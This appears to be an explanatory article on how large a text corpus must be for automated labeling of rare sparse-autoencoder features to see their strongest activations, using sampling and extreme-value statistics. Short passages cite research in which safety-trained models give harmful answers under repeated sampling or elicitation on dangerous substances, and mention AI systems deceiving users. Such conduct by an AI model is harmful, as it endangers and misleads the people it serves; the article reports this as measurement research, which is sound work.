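# Measuring whether a labeling corpus reaches the strong activation range of rare features

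## What a labeling corpus is, and what it means to reach a feature's strong range

Automated interpretability uses one language model to describe the internal parts of another in ordinary words. Here, those parts are features, which are patterns inside a model that respond to something in its input, such as Arabic script, a famous bridge or a bug in a program. A dictionary of features can have millions of entries, far too many for people to read through. So researchers have a program collect passages on which each feature responds, and a language model writes a label from those passages. The labeling corpus is the text the program searches, and it limits what the label can be about. If a rare feature responds only weakly to the text in the corpus, the language model still writes a label that looks like all the others.

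### Features and their activations

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, a vector $x$. Single entries of such vectors are often unreadable. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns to rewrite $x$ as a sum of a few active features out of a large dictionary. Its first half, the encoder, computes an activation for each feature $i$:

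$$f_i(x) = \text{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

Here $w_i$ is a list of weights that the SAE has learned for the feature, $b_i$ is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces any negative result with zero. Suppose the constant is −4. A token whose vector gives a product of 9 gets an activation of 5, and the feature fires. A token with a product of 3 would come out at −1, which ReLU turns into 0, and the feature stays silent. (Bricken and colleagues first subtract another constant vector from $x$. It comes to the same thing once one folds the difference into $b_i$.)

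The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector by adding up the active features, each multiplied by its activation. Training penalizes both a poor rebuild and high total activation, and the second penalty keeps most features at zero most of the time. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and fewer than 300 features were active on an average token.

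Activations have no natural unit, so a value of 5 means little unless you know how strongly the feature activates elsewhere. One feature may rarely exceed 6 while another reaches 60. SAEs also differ in their smallest possible nonzero activation. Some set everything below a learned cutoff to zero, so a feature's weakest activation in those SAEs is well above zero.

### How a feature gets its label

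This training doesn't name the features, and there is no true explanation to check a proposed one against. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one of the central problems of the field. A person can read passages on which a feature fires and guess what they share. In the paper's example, a feature that fires on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" is probably about mathematics, and one that fires on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" is about misspellings. Typical dictionaries have 16,384 to 262,144 features, so a machine has to do the guessing.

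*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source pipeline for this, and its three steps are reasonably representative of general practice.

1. Run the model and the SAE over the labeling corpus and record every activation. Paulo and colleagues used 10 million tokens, cut into stretches of 256.
2. For each feature, select some passages on which it fires and show them to the explainer, the language model that writes the label. Theirs saw 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the firing tokens marked and their activations listed.
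3. Give the label to a scorer, which is again a language model, along with passages that the explainer has not seen. The scorer has to pick out the passages on which the feature fires, and the label's score is its success rate.

Labeling corpora are small compared with the text used to train a language model. Neuronpedia, a public website with pages for millions of features, lists 36,864 passages of 128 tokens for one sparse autoencoder (SAE) on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, or about 4.7 million tokens in total. The passages come from the Pile, a large public text collection. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses about 500,000 tokens for writing labels and as many again for scoring them. Passage length matters as well as corpus size. The same Neuronpedia page gives the SAE's context size as 1,024 tokens, eight times the length of the passages shown, and Paulo and colleagues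 expect features active over long contexts to do poorly with 32-token examples.

In the selecting step, some researchers show the explainer only the passages with the highest activations. Others use quantile-stratified sampling, dividing the feature's activations into slices from weakest to strongest and drawing equally from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* combines the two, using up to ten top passages and five from each quarter of the range. The slices cover only the activations found in the corpus, so if those are all weak, the top slice is weak too.

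Scoring does not catch this because the held-out passages usually come from the same corpus or a similar one, so a label that describes weak firings is tested on more weak firings and scores well. Kim and colleagues ask several explainers and look for agreement, which is a sensible guard against one model's quirks, but explainers given the same weakly activating passages can agree on the same wrong label.

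### Putting numbers on strength

The firing rate $p$ of a feature is the share of tokens in a named corpus on which its activation is above zero (Bricken and colleagues call this "feature density", and Neuronpedia uses "activation density"). The observed maximum is the feature's highest activation in one corpus sample. The reference maximum is its highest activation in a stated pool of natural text, preferably one much larger and more varied than the corpus. Researchers judge the corpus against this reference maximum. The strong range starts at half the reference maximum unless a different fraction is given, and the strong share $q$ is the share of the feature's firings that lie in that range.

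Suppose a hypothetical feature fires 10,000 times in a reference pool of one billion tokens, so $p$ is one in 100,000. Its highest activation in the pool is 20, so the strong range starts at 10. Of the 10,000 firings, 200 are at 10 or above, so $q$ is 0.02. The rate of strong firings is $p \times q$, or one in 5 million tokens.

Now suppose a researcher labels the feature from 10 million tokens of the same sort of text. She should expect about 100 firings, two of them strong, though by chance she may get no strong ones. Suppose she gets 97 firings with a maximum of 7, or 35% of the reference maximum. She has more than enough passages to fill a prompt for the explainer, and sorted by activation, they look like the top examples of any other feature. If she set the threshold for strong firings at half her own corpus's maximum, it would be 3.5, and plenty of her passages would exceed it. She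 can see the problem only by comparing her maximum of 7 with the reference maximum of 20, which came from outside her corpus.

The threshold of one half is a convention and isn't derived from theory. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) use a similar threshold to evaluate machine-written text in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*. They record a feature's "corpus peak", its observed maximum over 10 million tokens, and one of their tests is whether the machine-written text reaches half of that peak. A stricter threshold shrinks $q$ and makes every corpus look worse.

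Labels usually describe a feature's strong firings because a feature contributes to the model's computation in proportion to its activation, so large values affect the output most. Bricken and colleagues concede that this argument is partly heuristic for models with many layers. Strong firings also tend to match a feature's label better than weak ones do. But they are only part of a feature's behavior, and Paulo and colleagues warn that labels written from top examples alone are crisp but too narrow.

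### Four ways a search can end

A feature may never fire in the corpus at all. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it was inactive over a sample of 10 million tokens. The definition has to include the sample size because a feature that is inactive for 10 million tokens can fire in the next 10 million. If a feature never fires in the corpus, the explainer has no examples to work from and writes no explanation, so the missing explanation is easy to see in the dictionary.

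A feature that fires only weakly in the corpus is a much worse problem. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature that fires strongly on transit infrastructure, including trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges, and even wormholes. It also fires weakly on other text, such as mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts. If the corpus contained only passages like these instructions, a competent explainer might well label the feature "assembly instructions", which would fit the passages but misdescribe the feature.

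A corpus can reach a feature's strong range but show it in only one kind of passage. The Golden Gate Bridge feature in the same work responds to the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and several other languages, and even in images. A corpus of English travel pages would easily reach its strong range, but could still lead to a label about English travel writing. De Schamphelaere and colleagues take no more than one passage per document when they collect corpus examples for an explainer. This removes repeats from a single page but cannot add a kind of text that the corpus lacks. The feature itself may also be narrow, and a single corpus is not enough to tell whether the narrowness comes from the feature or the corpus. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) point out that a feature whose score changes between Wikipedia and the Pile may simply belong to one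 domain.

The remaining possibility is that the feature fires strongly in passages that differ in topic, source and style. Only this supports a general label, meaning one meant to describe what the feature responds to wherever it fires. That support is limited to the range of text searched, but the variety gives the explainer a chance to separate what the passages share from where they came from.

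Of these four cases, only the silent feature is evident from the pipeline's output. In the other three, the pipeline produces the same kind of output, a short phrase with a score.

### Nobody knows the true maximum

Sorting features this way depends on the reference maximum, and that number is only a lower bound on what the feature can do. It would be convenient to compute the real ceiling from the SAE itself. The encoder formula does seem to offer one. De Schamphelaere and colleagues rewrite the product in it as

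$$w_i \cdot x = \cos(w_i, x)\,\lVert w_i \rVert\,\lVert x \rVert$$

where the cosine measures how closely the token's vector points along the feature's weights, and the other two factors are the lengths of the two vectors. A cosine cannot exceed 1, so for a vector of given length the activation cannot exceed $\lVert w_i \rVert \lVert x \rVert + b_i$. Unfortunately this is a fact about vectors, and the question is about text. There may be no passage in any language that makes the model produce a vector pointing exactly along $w_i$, and the best that real text can manage may lie far below the bound. Trying every passage is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{160}$ possible passages of 32 tokens.

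So a researcher can judge a corpus only by comparing it with other natural text or with inputs constructed for the purpose. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, use constructed inputs partly because scanning a fixed dataset can find only what the dataset covers. Constructed text can exceed a feature's stored maximum. *SAEExplainer* (2026) shows generated sentences that push a feature past the highest activation on its Neuronpedia page, and De Schamphelaere and colleagues see the same with their own generated text.

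One much stronger activation outside the corpus is enough to show that the corpus fell short for that feature. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that the corpus reached the strong range, especially if the reference pool is more of the same web text and has the same gaps. Constructed inputs avoid those gaps, but a passage can activate a feature strongly and still suggest the wrong account of what the feature does in ordinary use. That is a reason to define the reference maximum on natural text and treat constructed inputs as a separate check.

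This problem is probably worst for high-level features, which appear to track an abstract property or behavior, such as deception, rather than a word or topic. Web text contains a lot of writing about lies but probably few passages in which an AI system deceives the person it is talking to, though this is inferred from the nature of web pages and not measured. Templeton and colleagues caution that knowing about lies is different from lying. The labeling corpus for a chat model may not contain any conversations with that model. For example, Neuronpedia draws its examples for one dictionary of the chat-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B from about 3.1 million tokens of the Pile.

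## How many tokens are needed: what sampling theory says

A feature that fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and fires strongly in a share $q$ of those cases, should fire strongly

$$\lambda = N \times p \times q$$

times in a corpus of $N$ tokens. This is an average, and any one corpus can have more or fewer. If strong firings are rare and independent of one another, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The chance of getting at least $k$ of them is then

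$$P(\text{at least } k) = 1 - \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} \frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{j}}{j!}$$

For $k = 1$ this is $1 - e^{-\lambda}$, so a corpus large enough to contain one strong firing on average still has a 37% chance of containing none.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a feature fires on one token in a million, and its activations follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. The chance that a firing exceeds a level $w$ is then $e^{-w}$. This distribution keeps the mathematics simple, and it makes most firings weak and a few much stronger.

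The strong range depends on the reference maximum, so the first step is to work out how high the feature gets in a large pool. For $n$ independent firings, the expected maximum is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{n}$$

This follows from sorting the firings from weakest to strongest. The weakest of $n$ exponential values averages $1/n$. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the amounts by which the other $n-1$ values exceed the weakest follow the same distribution, so the gap to the next value averages $1/(n-1)$. The pattern continues up to the last gap, which averages 1. The strongest firing therefore averages the sum of these terms, which is 2.93 for 10 firings and 7.49 for 1,000.

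A reference pool of one billion tokens gives about 1,000 firings, so we take the reference maximum to be 7.49. The strong range starts at half of that, 3.74, so $q$ is $e^{-3.74}$, or about 0.024. A labeling corpus of 10 million tokens gives about 10 firings with an expected maximum of 2.93, which is 39% of the reference maximum. The expected number of strong firings is 10 million × one in a million × 0.024, or 0.24. The chance of getting at least one is 21%, so roughly four times out of five the explainer is given about ten passages, none of them strong.

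To be 95% sure of getting at least 20 strong firings, the average has to be 27.9 and not 20, because the researcher needs a margin against bad luck. The same calculation for other targets gives these corpus sizes:

| Examples wanted (95% sure) | Average count required | Tokens for firings of any strength | Tokens for strong firings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 3 million | 130 million |
| 10 | 15.7 | 16 million | 660 million |
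| 20 | 27.9 | 28 million | 1.2 billion |
| 40 | 50.9 | 51 million | 2.2 billion |

The two token columns differ by a factor of $1/q$, which is 42 here. A corpus of 28 million tokens will almost certainly contain enough firings of this feature to fill a 20-passage prompt, but on average it will contain less than one strong firing.

In practice, $q$ also has to be estimated. The reference pool in the example contains about 24 strong firings, and a Poisson count of 24 has a standard error of about 5, so the estimate is uncertain by around 20% even if the firings are independent.

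### What a silent corpus can tell you

When a feature never fires, the researcher can only put an upper limit on its firing rate. The chance that a feature with firing rate $p$ does not fire in $N$ independent tokens is $(1-p)^N$, which is close to $e^{-Np}$. This drops to 5% when $Np$ is about 3, so after $N$ tokens with no firing, one can be 95% confident that the rate is below $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

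For a feature that is dead by Templeton and colleagues' definition, the 95% upper limit on the firing rate is 3 firings in 10 million tokens. A feature at that limit would fire about 300 times in a billion tokens, which is plenty for a label. The 95% applies to each feature separately, so out of 100,000 features that all fire at exactly this rate, about 5,000 would not fire in 10 million tokens and would look dead.

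By the same rule, if none of the firings in a 10-million-token corpus is strong, the rate of strong firings is probably below 3 in 10 million. The true rate in the example is 0.24 in 10 million, less than a tenth of that limit. The ten weak firings also put a limit on $q$. Setting $(1-q)^{10}$ equal to 0.05 gives $q \approx 0.26$, so ten weak firings are compatible with a feature whose firings are strong a quarter of the time.

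A small sample of a language model's outputs can miss behavior that a larger sample reveals. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave safety-trained models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request.

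### Strong firings come in clusters

All of this assumes that the firings are independent, which they surely aren't. A page about a bridge mentions the bridge repeatedly, and a feature for it will fire strongly each time. Meteorologists have the same problem with hot days, which cluster in heatwaves.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and rare large values, describes this with the extremal index, $\theta$. According to *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026), this is the inverse of the average cluster size, and multiplying the number of strong values by it gives roughly the number of independent clusters. If strong firings come five to a passage, $\theta$ is 0.2, and 200 strong firings amount to about 40 separate events. The clusters themselves are approximately independent, so the Poisson formula still works as long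 as one counts clusters instead of firings:

$$\lambda_{\text{clusters}} = N \times p \times q \times \theta$$

For the example feature, clusters of five cut the expected number of strong passages in 10 million tokens from 0.24 to 0.047. The chance of seeing any falls from 21% to under 5%. Getting 20 separate strong passages with 95% probability takes 5.9 billion tokens, five times as many as before. The average distance from one cluster to the next is about 211 million tokens. The rule of three also weakens by a factor of five. If all of a feature's firings come in fives, 10 million tokens without a firing only limit its rate to 15 in 10 million.

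Five is an assumption, and the right number will differ between features. A feature for a rare typo might fire once per document, while one for legal language could fire on hundreds of tokens in a row. *Extremal clustering in non-stationary random sequences* (2019) describes a method that a researcher can use to estimate $\theta$ from the reference pool. A cluster starts when a value exceeds a high threshold and ends after a fixed number of values below it, and the estimate is the number of clusters divided by the number of values above the threshold. If that fixed number is 20 tokens, a travel article that names the bridge once per paragraph would count as many clusters, although it gives the explainer only one setting to learn from. For labeling, counting each document as one cluster probably makes more sense, and it fits with De Schamphelaere and colleagues' practice of taking one passage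 per document.

### How fast the maximum grows

The example got its value of $q$ from the exponential distribution, and the answer depends heavily on that choice. Pruszczyk and Schehr (2026), in *Extreme value statistics and some applications in statistical physics*, give the general formula. The maximum of $n$ independent values is below $w$ only if every one of them is, so if $F(w)$ is the chance that a single value is below $w$, the chance for the maximum is

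$$P(\text{maximum} \le w) = F(w)^n$$

The typical maximum of $n$ values is roughly the level that one value in $n$ exceeds. For exponential activations this level is $\ln n$, so collecting ten times as many firings always adds about 2.3. A bell curve has a thinner tail, and its maximum grows only as $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$ times the standard deviation. For a heavy-tailed distribution, where the chance of exceeding $w$ falls as $w^{-a}$, the maximum grows as $n^{1/a}$. If the distribution has an upper limit, the maximum approaches that limit as $n$ grows.

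The table below compares three different tails for the same illustrative feature, which fires on one token in a million in each case. The last column gives the number of tokens needed for a 95% chance of at least 20 strong firings, ignoring clusters.

| Tail | Expected maximum, 10 firings | Expected maximum, 1,000 firings | $q$ | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded (uniform between 0 and 1) | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 56 million |
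| Exponential (mean 1) | 2.93 | 7.49 | 0.024 | 1.2 billion |
| Heavy (chance of exceeding $w$ is $1/w^2$, for $w$ above 1) | 5.68 | 56 | 0.0013 | 22 billion |

With the bounded tail, ten firings reach 91% of the reference maximum, so the small corpus is large enough. With the heavy tail, they reach 10%. The reference pool then contains only one or two strong firings, and a much smaller corpus can't be expected to contain any. The number of tokens a feature needs therefore depends on the shape of its tail as well as its firing rate.

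Another problem in the exponential case is that the reference maximum keeps rising as the pool grows, which raises the threshold for the strong range. A pool of 10 billion tokens would put the expected maximum at 9.79 and the threshold at 4.89, reducing $q$ to 0.0075. The corpus needed for 20 strong firings would then grow from 1.2 to 3.7 billion tokens, even though the feature is the same. Two researchers with different pools can therefore disagree about whether the same corpus is adequate, and both can be right under their own definitions of the strong range.

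The maximum from a single corpus is also noisy. For exponential values, the spread of the maximum doesn't shrink as the sample grows. With ten firings, the maximum falls between 1.4 and 5.3 in nine corpora out of ten, so one small corpus can reach the strong range while another of the same size falls far short. Clustered firings reduce the effective sample size further. Pruszczyk and Schehr handle correlated data by cutting it into blocks, taking the maximum of each block and treating those maxima as independent. In the extreme case where a feature keeps the same strength throughout a passage, ten firings spread over two passages count as only two independent draws, with an expected maximum of 1.5.

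The encoder formula puts a ceiling on every feature's activations, but the ceiling is too loose to help. Templeton and colleagues rescale the model's vectors so that their average squared length equals the number of entries in them. With 4,096 entries, a typical vector has length 64, and a feature whose weights have length 1 has a ceiling of about 64 (leaving out the constant). The example feature has a reference maximum of 7.49. If its activations stayed exponential all the way up, it would take more than $10^{27}$ firings for the expected maximum to reach 64, so the feature effectively has no upper limit over any range a corpus can cover. A true ceiling would have to be even higher, since individual tokens can have much longer vectors than the average.

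### Forecasting from a small sample

If the tail has a regular shape, a researcher could measure it in a small corpus and predict the feature's highest activation in a large one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to a closely related problem, predicting how a model would behave over tens of thousands of queries after testing it on 1,000 or fewer. For each query they measured an elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behavior. Nearly all of these probabilities are tiny, and much of the risk comes from the few largest.

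Their method relies on the fact that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the share of values above a level is roughly a linear function of that level far enough out in the tail. For exponential activations it is exactly linear, since the logarithm of $e^{-w}$ is $-w$. They converted each probability $p$ into a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, fitted a line to the ten highest scores, and extended it to larger numbers of queries.

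For the main test, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast the maximum score from samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries and compared it with the true maximum among 10,000 to 90,000 others. Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, and 86% were when forecasting from 900 queries to 90,000. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores rather than a line to the top ten, did worse, underestimating the maximum 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line.

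These are good results for such a long extrapolation, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of 50. If that figure covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute errors were under 0.02 because the probabilities were so small, but absolute error matters less to a researcher working out a corpus size from a rate.

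Another of their tests is closer to estimating $p \times q$. They forecast how often a query's probability would exceed a fixed threshold when this happened too rarely to expect an example in the small sample. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, a factor of six, while the bell curve was off by more than three orders. A sixfold error in the strong rate would put the estimate of 1.2 billion tokens anywhere from 200 million to 7 billion. That is a crude estimate, but even its low end is 20 times larger than 10 million, so 10 million tokens would be too few.

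Applying the method to feature activations is an inference, and the straight-line fit would need checking for each feature. The method also needs more data than a small corpus has. With 100 million tokens, the example feature fires about 100 times, and its tenth-highest activation is around 2.3. The level that one firing in a thousand exceeds is 6.9, so the line has to be extrapolated upward by another 4.6. Ten values determine its slope to within about a third at best, so the forecast is 6.9 give or take 1.5. With 10 million tokens, the feature fires only about ten times, so the line would be fitted to all of its activations and would mostly describe the weak ones.

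Angell and colleagues get more out of small samples in a different way, with importance sampling. They push the model toward harmful answers, sample from this altered version, and weight each answer by how much less or more likely the original model was to give it. This matched the brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. A researcher labeling features could similarly oversample documents that seem likely to make a feature fire strongly, perhaps with a keyword search, and then weight them back to their true share of the corpus. This only works if the altered source can produce everything the original can. If the researcher searched only pages containing a keyword, the estimate would miss strong passages without it. Angell and colleagues deal with this by mixing some of the original model back in,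 and the researcher could likewise keep some ordinary documents in the sample.

### How many features a corpus covers

A labeling corpus has to serve a whole dictionary, so it's useful to know how many features reach a given number of examples. Rank the features from most to least frequent and assume that their firing rates fall as a power of the rank:

$$p_r = C\, r^{-(1+\alpha)}$$

A feature has at least $k$ expected examples if $N p_r \ge k$. Solving for the last rank that meets this condition gives

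$$r = \left(\frac{CN}{k}\right)^{1/(1+\alpha)}$$

So the number of covered features grows as $N^{1/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, ten times as many tokens cover only 4.6 times as many features, and doubling the number of covered features takes 2.8 times as many tokens. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) derives this curve for the skills a language model learns in training, assuming it learns a skill after seeing a certain number of examples. To apply the derivation to labels, we replace that number of examples with a required number of passages.

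For strong examples, the relevant rate is $p_r \times q$ instead of $p_r$. If every feature had the $q$ of 0.024 from the exponential example, coverage would fall to $0.024^{2/3}$, or about 8%, of its original value. A corpus with at least 20 expected firings for each of 10,000 features would have at least 20 expected strong firings for about 800 of them.

The value of $\alpha$ for real dictionaries is less clear. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, use the same power law and measure slopes of −0.74 and −0.57 in two dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. They interpret these slopes as an $\alpha$ of about 0.5 to 0.7, but by their own formula the slope should be $-(1+\alpha)$, which would make $\alpha$ negative. Taken at face value, slopes this shallow mean that coverage grows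 faster than the corpus, at least until the dictionary runs out of features. However, the measurements only run from rank 100 to rank 10,000. They leave out more than two thirds of the larger dictionary, including all of its rarest features, where the curve may well be steeper. Counting how many features pass the threshold at several corpus sizes seems safer than trusting an exponent.

Larger dictionaries also seem to need larger labeling corpora. Templeton and colleagues checked which elements, cities, animals and foods had their own features, and compared this with how often the words for them appeared in a stand-in for the training text. A concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so a concept near this threshold appears around once in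 12 million tokens. A labeling corpus of 10 million tokens would contain less than one mention of such a concept on average, and a mention might not make the feature fire strongly. A corpus would need about 330 million tokens to have a 95% chance of containing at least 20 mentions.

### Kinds of passage not yet seen

A corpus can contain plenty of strong firings and still miss some of the settings in which they occur. There is a neat estimate for this that I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. Sort the strong passages into kinds, for instance by topic and source, and count the kinds that appear exactly once. If there are $n$ passages and $n_1$ of these single-appearance kinds, then

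$$P(\text{next passage is of a new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{n}$$

A passage drawn at random from the sample has probability $n_1/n$ of being the only example of its kind, and therefore new compared with the rest of the sample. The next passage from the corpus should be in about the same position, so the chance that its kind is new should also be about $n_1/n$.

With 200 strong passages and 12 kinds that appear once, the estimate is that 6% of further strong passages would be of a kind new to the explainer. If ten passages all differ in kind, the estimate is 100%, and a general label is premature. If all ten are of the same kind, the estimate is zero, but up to a quarter of the feature's strong passages could still be of other kinds, by the same calculation as for ten weak firings.

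The estimate depends on how finely one sorts passages into kinds. "News articles" and "news articles about bridges" will give different numbers, and there is no correct level of detail. Clusters of related passages also bias the estimate. Five passages from a single forum thread make a kind found only there look well established, so each document should count once. The estimate measures only how common the missing kinds are, so a kind that makes up 0.1% of strong passages adds almost nothing to it, even if that kind contains the strongest activations.

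### More of the same text

All of these formulas use fixed values of $p$ and $q$, but both depend on the population of text. The rule of three puts an upper bound on how often a feature fires in text like the text already searched. The Good–Turing estimate covers new kinds of passage from the same source. Jones and colleagues likewise assume that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and leave the effect of a distribution shift to future work.

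Suppose a feature fires strongly only when a chat assistant corrects its own earlier answer, and that this happens on one token in 10,000 of chat transcripts. In a collection of encyclopedia articles its $q$ is zero, so $N \times p \times q$ is zero for any $N$. If one token in 100,000 of a web collection came from such transcripts, the researcher would need 28 billion tokens from that collection to have a 95% chance of at least 20 strong firings. She would need only about 280,000 tokens if she sampled the transcripts directly. She also couldn't tell from any statistic of the encyclopedia articles that the strong firings were missing, because the weak firings there could form a regular tail with a forecast maximum far below the true one.

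Even a less obvious difference between populations may matter. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording of a request, with no attempt to trick the model, could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They measured answers, not feature activations, but it would be surprising if activations never shifted in the same way.

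## What activation counts show in published dictionaries

The simplest check on a labeling corpus is to count how often each feature fires in it. Paulo and colleagues did this for two dictionaries of Google's Gemma 2 9B, using samples of 10 million tokens from the Pile and from RedPajama, another public text collection. Their figures are averages over the model's layers.

| Features | Corpus | Context length | Never fired | Fired 200 times or fewer |
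|---|---|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | RedPajama | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| 131,072 | RedPajama | 1,024 | 5% | not reported |
| 131,072 | The Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |
| 16,384 | RedPajama | 256 | not reported | about 10% |

In the first row, about 20,000 features per layer never fired, and another 20,000 fired between once and 200 times. The cutoff of 200 is probably practical. The explainer uses 40 passages and the scorer uses 100 more, so a feature needs at least 140 passages. Even 200 firings can be too few, because firings cluster. At five firings per passage, 200 firings yield only 40 passages, all of which go to the explainer, leaving none for scoring.

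### Corpus, context length and dictionary size

When only the text changed, from RedPajama to the Pile, the share of silent features fell from 15% to 1%. So at least 14% of the features, or about 18,000 per layer, fired somewhere in the Pile sample and nowhere in the RedPajama sample. If every feature fired at the same rate in both collections, two samples of equal size would leave about the same share silent, so some features must fire at different rates in the two. The likely reason is that the Pile is closer to the text on which Google trained these dictionaries. Paulo and colleagues trained a different set, for Llama 3.1 8B, on RedPajama.

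Lengthening the contexts from 256 to 1,024 tokens also helped, cutting the silent share on RedPajama from 15% to 5%. Most of the features that fired only in the longer RedPajama contexts don't need the extra length, because they also fired in 256-token contexts from the Pile. Of the 15% of features that were silent on short RedPajama contexts, at least 14 points fired on short Pile contexts and at least 10 points fired on long RedPajama contexts, so the two groups overlap by at least 9 points. It's not clear why the longer contexts helped. Perhaps short contexts often cut off the start of a document, which indicates what kind of text follows.

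On RedPajama, about 10% of the smaller dictionary's features fired 200 times or fewer, compared with 30% of the larger one's. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the larger dictionary learned more features specific to its training data. That may be right, but the difference in dictionary size would also produce a gap. Both dictionaries activate about 40 features on an average token, so 10 million tokens give each of them roughly 400 million firings, which the larger dictionary spreads over eight times as many features. Its average feature fires about 3,300 times, compared with 24,000 in the smaller one. A cutoff of 200 is therefore 6% of the larger dictionary's average and less than 1% of the smaller one's.

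Features in a larger dictionary are also often narrower versions of features in a smaller one. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in their smallest dictionary, two in the next and eleven in the largest. Each of the eleven will tend to fire less often than the original, even on a corpus with plenty of text about San Francisco. Distinguishing this effect from dataset-specific features would require counts on the Pile for both sizes of the Gemma dictionary, with a cutoff that scales with the average.

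### Silent features in the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries

Size has a much larger effect in the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained in 2024. Over 10 million tokens, about 2% of the features never fired in the dictionary with 1 million features, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million. That leaves about 1.0, 2.7 and 12 million live features. The third dictionary is eight times as large as the second but has only a little over four times as many live features.

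An average token activates fewer than 300 features, so 10 million tokens produce fewer than 3 billion activations. On average, each live feature gets at most 2,900 of these in the smallest dictionary and 260 in the largest. The average for the largest dictionary is therefore close to the cutoff of 200, and its typical live feature is probably below the cutoff, because a few common features usually account for much of the total.

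Some of the silent features may be rare ones that would fire in a longer sample, and others may be training failures that no text would activate. Templeton and colleagues expect better training to reduce the number of silent features, which suggests that they consider many of them failures. After one sample, the rule of three gives the same upper limit on firing rate for both kinds. A second sample of the same size would help to distinguish them, because a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average would have a 63% chance of firing in it, while a failed feature would stay silent.

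### How rare a concept can be and still have a feature

To find out whether a concept had its own feature, Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short prompt such as "The physicist Richard Feynman" and recorded the five most active features on the last token. Claude 3 Sonnet then wrote an explanation of each feature from text that activates it, and a person judged whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists did not count, though adding "especially Richard Feynman" was just enough to qualify it.

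These judgments are the basis for the threshold frequency of slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 single-word concepts in each of four categories and counted mentions by searching for the name with a space on either side. The search was crude, since it counted every "lead" as a mention of the metal, but the pattern held in all three dictionaries. When they multiplied each concept's frequency by the number of live features, the three curves nearly coincided. They mention Zipf's law as a possible reason, because under that law the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. A dictionary with features for only the $n$ most common concepts would therefore have a threshold near $1/n$.

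The 330 million tokens that give a 95% chance of 20 mentions in the case of the largest dictionary come to about 28 tokens per live feature, which gives a rough rule for a dictionary of any size:

$$N \approx 28 \times (\text{number of live features})$$

The two smaller Claude dictionaries would need about 29 million and 76 million tokens. Templeton and colleagues expect that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live features, and labeling that dictionary would take 28 billion tokens. They similarly argue that training data has to grow in proportion to the number of features if an SAE must see each one a fixed number of times.

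The rule also provides a rough check on the Gemma counts. Under the rule, a dictionary with 131,072 features needs only 3.7 million tokens, and a concept at the threshold should appear about 76 times in 10 million. Almost every feature for such a concept should therefore activate at least once. Almost all features did on the Pile, but 15% did not on RedPajama. The check is only rough because the rule comes from another model and a narrow class of concepts. Like the comparison between the two collections, it suggests that RedPajama was the wrong kind of text for this dictionary, rather than too little text.

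Templeton and colleagues identified a concept's feature by its label when they measured the threshold, so they counted a mislabeled feature as missing. For example, Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. The dictionary is probably incomplete, as they conclude, but some of the missing boroughs could have features whose labels describe something else. This would happen most often for the rarest concepts, where the explainer had the least evidence. The true threshold may therefore be lower than the measured one, in which case reaching it would take a larger corpus.

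Mention counts can differ from firing counts. Templeton and colleagues' country features fire on descriptions of a country as well as on its name, so they can fire more often than the name appears. A model may also represent a concept with a combination of features instead of a dedicated one. In their example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City.

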